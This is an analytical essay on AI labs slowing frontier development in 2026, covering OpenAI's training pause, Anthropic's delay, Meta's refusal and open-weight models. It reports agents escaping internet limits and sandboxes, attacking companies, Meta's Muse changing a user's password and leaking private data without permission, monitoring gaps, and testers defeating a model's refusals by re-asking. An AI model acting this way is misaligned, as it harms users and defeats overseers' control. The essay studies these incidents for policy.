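On 20 September a model in training got round OpenAI's limits on internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use, but only for its most capable models. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's two conditions for restarting, which were that staff confirm they had closed the gap and that they test the system further by attacking it themselves. OpenAI also gave up training the model involved.

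The pause ended on 1 October, but OpenAI did not disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* repeats that figure. Eleven days before 1 October was the day of the incident, but OpenAI decided on the wider pause only after it had stopped the first run, so much of the other work may have been paused for less than 11 days.

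The late disclosure matters for any lab that would slow down only if others did. For 22 days after OpenAI resumed training, outsiders had reason to believe that it was still paused. A rival that had stopped training in response, and planned to restart when OpenAI did, would have restarted three weeks late.

OpenAI used the pause to find weaknesses in its research systems and repaired them before resuming. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of these systems, and they found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from closed environments and reached the live internet. The company also reported finding no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. Outside confirmation is more limited. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses, including one that could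 have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

During this pause, on 28 September, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The halt delayed the release rather than training, so it hurt OpenAI's sales and publicity more than its progress. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by 17 November, so the replacement came about seven weeks after the halt at most.

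### Anthropic's later start

Anthropic made smaller cuts first. At the end of July it disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations during tests. In a post on 31 August, it wrote that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks.

The bigger step came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that pretraining of the next frontier model would start in January instead of November. He said the delay was not caused by a security incident or a credible worry about one. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the extra time is for protecting the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and improving its alignment. Anthropic is also building restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and says it has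 found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Anthropic's slowdown includes staff moves as well as the change of date. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, mostly from the teams that do reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models). It is now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. The July count of signatures suggests that Anthropic has somewhat over 5,000 employees, so this second group would be about 2 per cent of them. The share of its capabilities researchers being moved must be larger, but Anthropic has not given that figure.

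Anthropic will also try its 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. The law that Amodei proposed in the same essay would make every lab wait 60 to 90 days, as the Greek technology site InfoCom points out. He apparently thinks a wait four to six times as long would be reasonable if it also bound Anthropic's rivals. The difference is what one would expect from a company willing to slow down only a little on its own, though it might just reflect a cautious first trial.

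As of early December, the harm from the pretraining delay is unknown because the original start date has only just passed. No customer has yet gone without a model that would have been available on the original schedule.

### Did anyone overtake them?

Google kept releasing models, including Gemini 4 models in October and November, but the two labs that had slowed down were still ahead of it on the Artificial Analysis index in November. OpenAI did much worse in the ranking by users' votes, which Google led.

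OpenAI moved into second place on the index only with GPT-6.2 Astra, so it ranked lower before 17 November and may have lost ground for part of the autumn. The pauses alone would not explain this. OpenAI once had a reputation for being years ahead, but DT Next described Google, Anthropic and others as having caught up by April, months before any of these delays.

A slowdown also takes time to show up in rankings. Labs do most of a model's training before outsiders can test it, so a pause in September mainly delays models that would have come out later. Anthropic's delay cannot affect the scores until the model it postponed would have gone on sale, probably in 2027.

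The labs' problems also overlapped. KTVU lists an intrusion by a Meta model, reported in August, and three by Google's Gemini, which dated from May but which Google disclosed in September. OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back some work in the summer, so neither could get ahead by the full length of the other's pause. An accident at only one lab would have been a harder test of the fear of falling behind.

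There is little sign that either company slowed down because the other had. OpenAI attributed its pauses to its own incidents and Astra's abilities, and Anthropic attributed its delay to a higher standard of safety. The two also slowed at different times in the autumn, since OpenAI had resumed training weeks before Anthropic's original start date. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI with Meta, which was speeding up, although Meta too later reported delaying a Muse model over safety.

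In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he wanted voluntary slowdowns "to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". Ghaffary and Metz report in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff* that Altman told staff OpenAI might pace its work together with several other labs, but that some might not agree. Like a lab in the two-lab game, he was unsure whether his rivals would slow down, and the delays of 2026 did little to help him predict it.

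A better measure would track each lab's internal capabilities from month to month. OpenAI offered one on 30 November, when it published the history of its models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. A pause that slowed progress might appear there as a flat stretch. But the values come from OpenAI's internal code and outsiders cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI's Pachocki concedes that the numbers are hard to compare between labs and leave out the gains models make by reasoning step by step.

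### Revenue, users and shares

Sales figures are even less suited to measuring the effect of the delays. In April, before the delays, more than 900 million people regularly used ChatGPT, and Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, a growth rate of between 35 and 50 per cent a month.

A company growing this fast can lose a lot of revenue without its revenue ever falling. If Anthropic's growth had stopped for two weeks and then resumed at the old rate, its revenue from then on would have been about 15 per cent lower than without the pause. Someone comparing April with December would still have seen a large increase. To find the loss, they would need to know how fast the company would have grown without the pause.

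OpenAI said on 30 November that its September pause had hurt it competitively. The company is in the best position to know, and the claim is plausible, since it did not use its most capable models in its research while its rivals kept working. But OpenAI did not say whether it had lost customers, research time or its place in a ranking. It also made the claim in support of common standards, which would spare it the same harm in future, so it had some reason to emphasise the loss.

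Anthropic's share price is a more direct, though crude, signal. The company raised $81 billion on 19 November in the largest public offering on record. On 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, its shares rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45, according to an Associated Press report on WSOC-TV's website.

If investors believed that a six-week delay would let rivals take Anthropic's customers, the share price should have fallen. They may have thought that six weeks was too short to matter, or that better security was worth more than speed. Other factors may also have affected the price, since the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and the same essay proposed laws that would slow Anthropic's competitors. One day's trading can't show which explanation is right, but it is some evidence that a listed company can mention slowing down without an immediate fall in its share price.

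### Accidents, short pauses and share sales

Amodei writes in his second essay that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. thezvi answers that Anthropic sometimes accepts near-term losses to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it little choice in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

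OpenAI was certainly forced to slow down to some extent. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the August announcement in the context of growing scrutiny of labs whose models had escaped from tests. A week before the announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders had written to Altman, Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to demand that they stop developing AI. OpenAI's agents had also just attacked another business, so it had to repair its systems whatever it thought about pacing. The hold on the largest run is harder to explain this way, because OpenAI continued it after the two-week pause to gather evidence that its models were aligned. Anthropic's pretraining delay is the clearest exception, if Amodei's account of its cause is right.

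Rivals can overtake a paused lab just as easily whether it chose to pause or was forced to. A forced pause is therefore still a fair test of how far a lab falls behind when it stops. But anyone relying on voluntary restraint needs to know whether the lab would stop again without an accident, and a forced pause is poor evidence that it would.

A stronger complaint is that the pauses were too short to test anything. OpenAI's two pauses in training add up to 25 days at most, and if American labs are typically a few months apart, a lab could lose 25 days and keep its place. Research also continued in the meantime, and better methods make later training more productive. Fortune (2026) reported that in early September OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for each day its human researchers worked.

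Altman replies to such complaints that pacing never meant stopping. In posts on 14 September, quoted in Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026), he wrote that monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) "have significant costs". He added that competitive pressure among American companies should not justify recklessness.

The figures partly support his view. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. If a lab had a fixed supply of computing power and monitored everything it ran, a ten-week job would take twelve weeks. Over a year the lab would lose nearly nine weeks of work, more than twice the combined length of OpenAI's two pauses. The true loss is smaller, because the estimate covers only running models and the extra computing power needed varies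 widely between jobs. Still, a modest permanent slowdown can set a lab back more than a dramatic pause, and it attracts much less attention from rivals who might match it.

METR estimates that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as it did a year earlier. If so, a six-week delay now holds back about as much progress on well-specified tasks as a twelve-week delay would have in late 2025. This makes Amodei's description of the delay as substantial easier to accept, but it also means that the company can make up the same amount of progress in half the time.

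The timing also raises suspicion. Both companies had filed confidentially for public offerings earlier in the year, and a reputation for caution could reassure investors who had read about rogue agents all summer. But Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after its offering, too late to raise the price at which it sold its shares. A sceptic could answer that Anthropic waited until it had the money before admitting to the delay.

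OpenAI's behaviour has more than one possible explanation. It advertised its caution in August and its speed in September, when it greeted Astra with talk of AGI. A company preparing to sell shares might well want to show both, but so might a company that sincerely wanted safer training and still had to compete for customers.

Amodei says that he will extend Anthropic's wait if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. That decision could be better evidence than the delays so far of whether a lab will slow down when it fears falling behind. Anthropic would risk little by waiting longer if it still led the rankings, but if OpenAI or Google had just released a stronger model, it would have to choose between keeping to its safety standard and trying to regain the lead.

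## Why did Meta refuse, and does one refusal defeat the plan?

Meta is the only one of the five labs whose chief executive has openly rejected a coordinated slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg rejected it in mid-September 2026, days after Amodei's essay, and less than four weeks later Meta released a model that scored close to the best in the world. His reasons differ from the usual ones. Unless other labs copy Meta or Meta pulls ahead of them, its refusal does less harm than it seems to, even if it looks like proof to anyone who worries that some lab will always keep going.

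### Zuckerberg's case

Labs that won't slow down alone usually say that their rivals would overtake them. Zuckerberg argues instead that the careful lab will win. He wrote on X that trust and alignment were becoming what sets models apart. Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026) quotes his warning that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind". He reasoned that people will refuse to use agents that are misaligned with them, and that labs also face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. A lab that finds a problem can slow down without asking others to, as he said Meta did when it delayed its personal agent, Muse, for several months.

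He also wrote that labs should commit most of their computing power to "serving people rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement" (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026).

Zuckerberg kept to this position in later interviews. He told NBC News that he saw no need for "some kind of industrywide coordination" because there was already "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right", according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). In October he told the Financial Times that AI could be "engineered with normal guardrails" and declined to estimate the chance of mass destruction, in an interview carried by The Irish Times as *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’* (2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to AI labs, has a similar view. He thinks a company should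 pause if its own operations are getting out of control, but he rejects predictions that AI will destroy humanity.

If Zuckerberg is right, the fear of falling behind should make labs safer. In the two-lab game, a lab that slowed down to fix its models would be more likely to lead, so the labs would not need an agreement to slow down.

Zuckerberg does worry about falling behind a rival, but a foreign one. In an August essay, he warned that any policy that delayed American models, even by a month, could seriously damage the country's lead, according to *Mark Zuckerberg*, an article on the Italian technology site Punto Informatico. *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) describes the essay as a 6,500-word case for American open models. In it, Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Someone who believes that might well see a pact among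 the leading labs as a way for them to stay in front.

Meta also had a commercial reason to dislike such a pact. It was behind in August, and it would take longer to catch up if every lab slowed down in proportion, but less time if only its rivals did. This is a reason to test Zuckerberg's arguments, though it doesn't make them wrong.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, runs the division that builds the Muse models, and his public remarks have mostly been about speed. In June he said that "all of the labs are dramatically scaling up their models" and that Meta was on a "much faster trajectory" after a year of work, according to Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta’s Muse Spark as an ‘Appetizer’* (2026). In October he said that his team had already begun work on "larger and more scaled models", as Griffin (2026) reported in *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive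 push*. He was not discussing coordination on either occasion, but he did not sound as if he wanted Meta to slow down.

### What customers notice

The argument about customers holds for many faults. An agent that buys goods from a fraudulent website is a bad product, and a company that fixes it will probably sell more. Some of that work should also help with the dangers that worry Amodei, since an agent that ignores its instructions is a problem for customers and for safety.

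But customers mainly notice what an agent does to them. Zuckerberg wrote that people won't want agents that are "misaligned with them", and an agent can serve its user perfectly while harming someone else. For example, a user who asks an agent to break into a stranger's computer gets what they wanted if it succeeds. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a sale an externality, and buyers have little reason to pay a company to reduce it. Most of the damage from a rogue swarm of agents would be an externality.

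Customers also cannot control what happens inside a lab. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test before they attacked Hugging Face. Punto Informatico reports that Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, attacked a real company while the security firm Irregular was evaluating it. Customers could not have prevented either attack by choosing a different product. They also could not reject a model that a lab kept to itself and used only to build the next one.

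Even faults that affected users directly have not hurt Muse much so far. It gave one user's address to a seller on Facebook Marketplace without permission and read another's private text messages, according to The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent*. Over the same weeks, its daily users rose from about 250,000 in mid-September to 1.8 million in early October. By 21 October it had roughly 2.5 million, according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*. Six weeks is a short time, and incidents this rare may never have reached most users. Still, Meta's own figures do not yet show customers punishing misalignment as reliably as Zuckerberg says they do.

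### What a court can charge for

In August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of US states that its social media harmed children and teenagers. That is only about 1 per cent of the company's value, which The Irish Times puts at $1.8 trillion. The states could also bring their claims only after the alleged harm had happened, and liability after the fact is little use if the harm is irreversible.

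Liability has a further limit, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose that a lab worth $1.8 trillion raises the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 1 to 4 per cent when it races. The added expected harm is 3 per cent of $10 trillion, or $300 billion, but the lab's added expected liability is at most 3 per cent of $1.8 trillion, or $54 billion. Other people bear at least 82 per cent of the added expected harm. If the lab cares only about money, it will race for any gain above $54 billion, even if the gain is less than the $300 billion in added expected harm.

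This shortfall disappears for smaller disasters. Meta could in principle pay for the damage done by the botnet that Amodei described, which might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. But a court would have to establish whose agents caused the damage, and that might be hard if they had spread across hijacked computers worldwide.

Liability also deters a lab only to the extent that the lab expects to pay damages. An executive who thinks a catastrophe is extremely unlikely will expect to pay almost nothing for one, whatever the true risk. Zuckerberg told NBC that much of the debate was "filled with doom", so the threat of being sued over a catastrophe probably deters him less than it would Amodei. Liability would deter him more from harms he thinks are likely, such as an agent leaking private data or spending a user's money without permission.

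### How the Muse delay ended

Zuckerberg's best evidence is Meta's delay of its agent Muse. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, said the company had a version it could have released by April. In tests with employees, the agent had sometimes disobeyed commands or led people to buy from fraudulent websites, so Meta spent months on its safety features and released it on 8 September. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," Zuckerberg wrote. He later told interviewer Joanna Stern that the delay was right for both people and Meta, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg Admits AI Moved Faster Than Metaverse Vision*.

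Meta badly wanted a success but held back a promising product without any agreement, which supports his view. The Indian Express gives a less flattering account of how the delay ended. In August, an agent from Instinct, a startup with 14 employees, was quickly becoming popular. Three unnamed people with knowledge of a meeting that month said that Zuckerberg feared losing Meta's edge and declared Muse ready despite the risks. Two of them said that Wang and Nat Friedman, Meta's head of AI product, knew about safety concerns from recent tests. In one of those tests, Muse had changed a user's password without permission. A Meta spokesperson disputed that pressure from Instinct had led to the release.

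The accounts of the private meeting are anonymous, which is a reason for some caution, and Muse may have been nearly ready anyway after months of safety work. But the public dates fit the account. If the account is accurate, Meta waited while its agent had no popular rival and stopped waiting when one appeared. The Muse delay would then be a good example of the problem that Amodei wants labs to solve together.

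Meta was also under real pressure from OpenAI, which announced its own agent, Dots, three weeks after Muse came out. If Meta had waited another month, OpenAI would have been the first large AI company to offer such a product.

Meta also delayed a product rather than the research behind it. It released Muse Spark 1.1 in July, and Wang had said in June that a stronger model was already in training. Amodei wants labs to slow the growth of capabilities, and ChinaTalk's analysis does not count such a delay as pacing. Zuckerberg told the Financial Times that Meta had at times slowed its internal AI work for safety, which would be closer to what Amodei wants, but the interview includes no dates or details.

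Zuckerberg is proud of a delay of several months, though he had warned that a one-month delay could end America's lead. The two positions are compatible if he objects only to rules that hold back every American lab at once. When one lab delays on its own, the others can still keep the country ahead. But they can also take that lab's customers, which gives it a reason to cut the delay short.

### Computing power for people

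Of Zuckerberg's arguments, his suggestion about computing power is closest to Amodei's plan, since both men want labs to put less effort into recursive self-improvement. According to Business Standard, Zuckerberg added that Meta had already pledged most of its computing power to products for people and that its rivals could do the same.

He promised a share of computing power rather than an amount, so the amount used for research could still grow. Meta expected to invest between $125 billion and $145 billion in 2026, mostly to expand its AI work, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. If a lab doubled its computing power and cut the share it uses for research from 50 to 40 per cent, it would devote most of its computing power to serving people but still have 60 per cent more for research than before. Outsiders also cannot check how Meta divides its computing power.

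The promise may restrict Meta very little at the moment. Muse can operate its own virtual computer in one of Meta's data centres, which makes it expensive to run. Banyan Hill reports that Zuckerberg gave this as one reason Meta has not launched Muse worldwide. A company with more demand than it can serve would direct a lot of computing power to its customers anyway. Zuckerberg wants to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. The promise will begin to restrict Meta only when it has computing power to spare, which will happen if it reaches that target and demand grows more slowly than efficiency.

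Zuckerberg told the Financial Times that Meta was "already working on the next step up" and that progress would probably feel "quite a bit faster from here". Meta has not offered to limit the total computing power it uses for self-improvement, which would be a real form of pacing that outside inspectors could check.

### What Meta has accepted

Meta has joined some common efforts. Zuckerberg played a key role in drafting the White House accord, in which companies accept principles for regulating themselves, though critics say it falls far short of a formal system of global governance. Since he helped write it, he evidently accepts some joint commitments and objects only to one that sets the pace of AI development.

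He also calls outside testing "industry best practice" and wants more independent evaluators. He wrote that Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Wang leads, already uses them "in several areas". This is a weaker check than the embedded evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit, because Meta can choose which areas to have tested. Even so, the test in which Muse Spark 1.1 attacked a real company suggests that outsiders already see some of Meta's more serious problems.

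Other labs have begun to cooperate without Meta. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said in September that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Not everyone at Meta shares Zuckerberg's view. Shengjia Zhao, who signed the employees' statement in July, is chief scientist of Meta Superintelligence Labs, a post he got in 2025, according to Capacity Media's *Meta’s AI struggles*. That post gives him a senior role in building the Muse models. The statement did not ask any lab to slow down, so he could sign it and still oppose a coordinated slowdown. But it did say that companies are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's claim that each lab already has the incentive to go at a safe speed.

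### Meta's return to the frontier

A refusal matters more if it comes from a lab near the front, and Meta was behind for most of the previous year. Llama 4, the model it released in April 2025, disappointed nearly everyone. In *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, explained that Meta had put all its new ideas into Llama 3 and had not prepared longer-term research for its successor, so it fell behind on methods such as step-by-step reasoning. Zuckerberg then hired Wang and spent billions on researchers and data centres.

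Muse Spark, the first major model from the new team, came out in April 2026. The independent testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 52 points, which put it among the top five, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. But Wang said in June that it was "not at the tier of the leading frontier models". In July, Bosworth said Meta was still renting models from competitors, and early versions of Muse had run on Anthropic's.

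Meta released two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October. Wang said Muse Wonder took about ten times as much computing power to train as Muse Spark, according to CzechCrunch's *Zuckerberg ukázal AI, která má dostat Metu na vrchol*. The table compares scores from Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. One column comes from Artificial Analysis and the other from Meta's own index of how well models serve as personal assistants.

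| Model | Artificial Analysis index | Meta's own index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 58 | 55.2 |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 56 | 59.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 53 | 54.5 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 52 | 54.3 |

Meta's best model ranks first on Meta's own index, but on the independent one it ranks second to Opus 5.5, tied with Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5. Companies choose tests that suit their products, so the independent index is the better guide. Griffin adds that developers can game benchmarks, and that a good score doesn't always mean good performance in practice. Meta also limits access to Wonder Full, offering it only to subscribers of its coding tool, while businesses can build on the ordinary Muse Wonder, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*.

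Artificial Analysis changed its scale between April, when Muse Spark scored 52, and October, when Muse Wonder scored 52, so the equal scores do not mean there was no progress. Llama 4 is a better comparison, since it scores 10 on the October scale.

Meta's Wonder Full scored three points higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was released 39 days earlier. So Meta was back among the leaders in October, as Zuckerberg claimed. It was further from the lead in November, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, nine points more than Wonder Full had in October, although Muse Wonder still came fourth in the ranking by users' votes.

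### One holdout among five

Four careful labs out of five still reduce the danger, even when the fifth is a capable lab that refuses to join the slowdown. A disaster at that lab could still harm everyone, however careful the others had been.

An invented example shows by how much. Suppose that each of the five labs has a 4 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it races and a 1 per cent chance if it slows down and uses the time for safety work. Suppose also that a disaster at one lab does not affect the chance of a disaster at another. If one lab races and the other four slow down, the chance of no disaster is 0.96 × 0.99⁴, or about 92.2 per cent, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 7.8 per cent.

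| Labs that race | Chance of a disaster | Share of the full benefit that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 100% |
| One | 7.8% | 79% |
| Two | 10.6% | 58% |
| Three | 13.3% | 38% |
| Four | 15.9% | 19% |
| All five | 18.5% | 0% |

A slowdown by all five labs would lower the risk by 13.6 percentage points. If one refuses, the other four still lower it by 10.7 points, or nearly four fifths as much, even though the holdout accounts for about half of the risk that remains.

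A refusal does more damage if it leads other labs to speed up again. More than half of the benefit remains if one lab follows the holdout, but most of it is lost if two do. The danger from a refusal therefore comes largely from imitation, which was also the strongest pattern in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment.

By the same arithmetic, labs that endorse a slowdown but don't slow down are as harmful as labs that refuse, although Meta's refusal at least lets the others know what to expect. The leaders of SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed pacing without committing to it. If both companies kept racing alongside Meta, the chance of a disaster would be 13.3 per cent, even though only Meta had refused.

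The holdout might also become more dangerous when its rivals slow down, for example if it saw a chance to win and dropped its precautions. If its own risk rose from 4 to about 8 per cent, half the benefit of the other four labs' slowdown would disappear. Above about 15 per cent, the slowdown would leave the world worse off than a race among all five.

The danger is different if all the risk comes from the first lab to take a particular step, such as building an AI that can improve itself without help. Suppose the risk is 4 per cent if that lab is racing and 1 per cent if it is going slowly. If Meta is the only lab racing and has a 20 per cent chance of getting there first, the overall risk is 1.6 per cent. If it has an 80 per cent chance, the risk is 3.4 per cent. One refusal therefore removes most of the plan's benefit if the lab that refuses is more likely than not to get there first, and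 its chances of doing so rise when its rivals slow down.

All of this depends on how independent the labs' risks are. If every disaster had the same underlying cause, such as a flaw in a training method that all five labs use, the most reckless lab would always be the one to trigger it. The total risk would then equal that lab's risk, 4 per cent, whether one lab raced or all five did, and the weakest-link claim would be true. Real labs fall between that case and full independence. They share methods and hire one another's staff, but their incidents in 2026 happened at different times and in different systems, and a lab that fixed its own systems could still prevent some of the harm.

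### What the other labs did after Meta refused

Meta's refusal did not stop OpenAI or Anthropic from slowing down, and there was no sign that autumn that it had made them speed up. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models within a week of Zuckerberg's post and halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. Anthropic announced its pretraining delay seven weeks after Muse Wonder came out, when it knew that Meta was competing again. Neither company seems to have slowed down because of anything Meta did.

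On 22 September, a week after Meta refused, OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Geo News' *Meta unveils Muse Wonder models in fresh push into frontier AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic added Claude Haiku 5.5 in early October. These releases are weak evidence of how the labs reacted to Meta, because labs do most of the work on a model long before releasing it.

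In September, The Daily Upside's *Meta Keeps Muse Momentum as Rivals Push New AI Models* described Meta as "pulling ahead as the wider industry slows down". It cited 2.5 million downloads of the Muse app in two weeks, more than Claude or SpaceXAI's Grok. But Muse was then the only personal agent from a large technology company, so it would probably have done well however fast research moved elsewhere. The article also said Meta had dropped out of the race to build the most powerful model, and Muse Wonder appeared three weeks later.

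The record since September does not support the idea that one refusal makes the other labs speed up again, but it can't rule out a less obvious effect. OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed down only a little, and both want common rules before they do more. They might have slowed down more if Meta had joined them, though they would still have had to worry about SpaceXAI and the Chinese labs.

There is slightly more support for the worry that Meta could reach a dangerous capability first, but Meta has not done so yet. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cyber capability six weeks before Meta released Muse Wonder. Wonder Full beats Astra on the general index, but both Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 beat it on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well agents use a computer's command line. OpenAI and Anthropic also appear to be further along in using AI to speed up their own research. The labs that say they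 want to slow down are probably closer than Meta to the dangerous capabilities that Amodei stresses.

That could change quickly, because Meta went from 10 points to 56 on the same scale in two generations of models and says it is speeding up. Meta passed Astra's score about six weeks after Astra came out, and Anthropic's delay is also six weeks. Release dates are a rough guide to what each lab has in private, and Anthropic began its delay with a lead of several points. But if Anthropic extends the delay well beyond January while Meta keeps its current pace, Meta's chance of arriving first will rise.

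## How do open-weight models change the calculation?

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta could still change its mind about a slowdown, or a law could force it to slow down, but neither would affect models that people have already downloaded. In 2026 the best open-weight models came from Chinese companies and trailed the best closed models by three to ten months, depending on the measure. A lab thinking about slowing down has to consider what customers and attackers could do with those models in the meantime. It also has to consider how much the developers of those models learn from the leading labs, because a slowdown at the leading labs might slow those developers too.

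### What a free model does to a cautious lab

Everyone has access to the capabilities of a downloadable model. If a closed lab refuses to sell a capability that a free model already has, neither its customers nor attackers lose much. Free models are now fairly capable. Z.ai, a Chinese company formerly called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

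Capabilities released in an open-weight model also stay available. A company that finds a dangerous fault in a closed model can withdraw it, ban users or add monitoring. A developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up these options, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Users can remove the safeguards and pass on copies. AISI's testers hardly needed to remove the safeguards from DeepSeek's V4-Pro, because it only occasionally refused a hacking task and they got round the refusals by asking again a few times.

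Free models also limit what a closed lab can charge. At advertised prices, a long simulated cyberattack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, against an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28, a ratio of about 45 to one. (AISI ran the open models on other companies' servers, so its real costs may have differed.)

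Customers will pay such a premium only for work the cheaper model can't do. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that this category is shrinking. They think nobody used DeepSeek's R1 model for economically valuable work in 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic past $65 billion in annualized revenue. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the closed labs have less to worry about because their best models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. That should reassure a lab going at full speed, but one that slowed down would add fewer such tasks, so its prices would fall towards the cost of running a free model, leaving less money for safety work and everything else.

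A newcomer can start from the weights and skip the initial stage of training. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 this way. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to later training. In principle, anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 could have tried the same thing. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers were already building products on Chinese open models by July.

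*Thomson* (2026), a paper from a developer that started with someone else's open-weight model, goes further, arguing that after a few more rounds of training the dependence on that model hardly matters and the result could surpass some of the world's most competitive models. This is a hope rather than a finding, and the paper concedes that some properties a model acquires early in training may be hard to change later.

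The last difficulty is that a company cannot recall an open-weight model it has already released. If Z.ai promised to slow down, GLM-5.2 would still be available under an open-source licence with no regional limits. An agreement could cover the next generation, though, because training a much stronger model still takes computing power that few companies have.

### How far behind are they?

How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, and estimates differ. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis index. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares 17 benchmarks separately. AISI tested only cyber skills, and Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* has a later cyber estimate.

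| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Combined index | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Combined index | 4 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 only | 3.4 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4–7 |
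| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6–7 |

For its May estimate, Epoch took the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May, then looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because Epoch recalculated the scores many times from randomly resampled data and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in only 5 per cent of the trials. If the open model's main score has to be higher, the lag grows to six months. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5).

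Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for public ones. Closed labs also keep some of their best models to themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos for much of that period.

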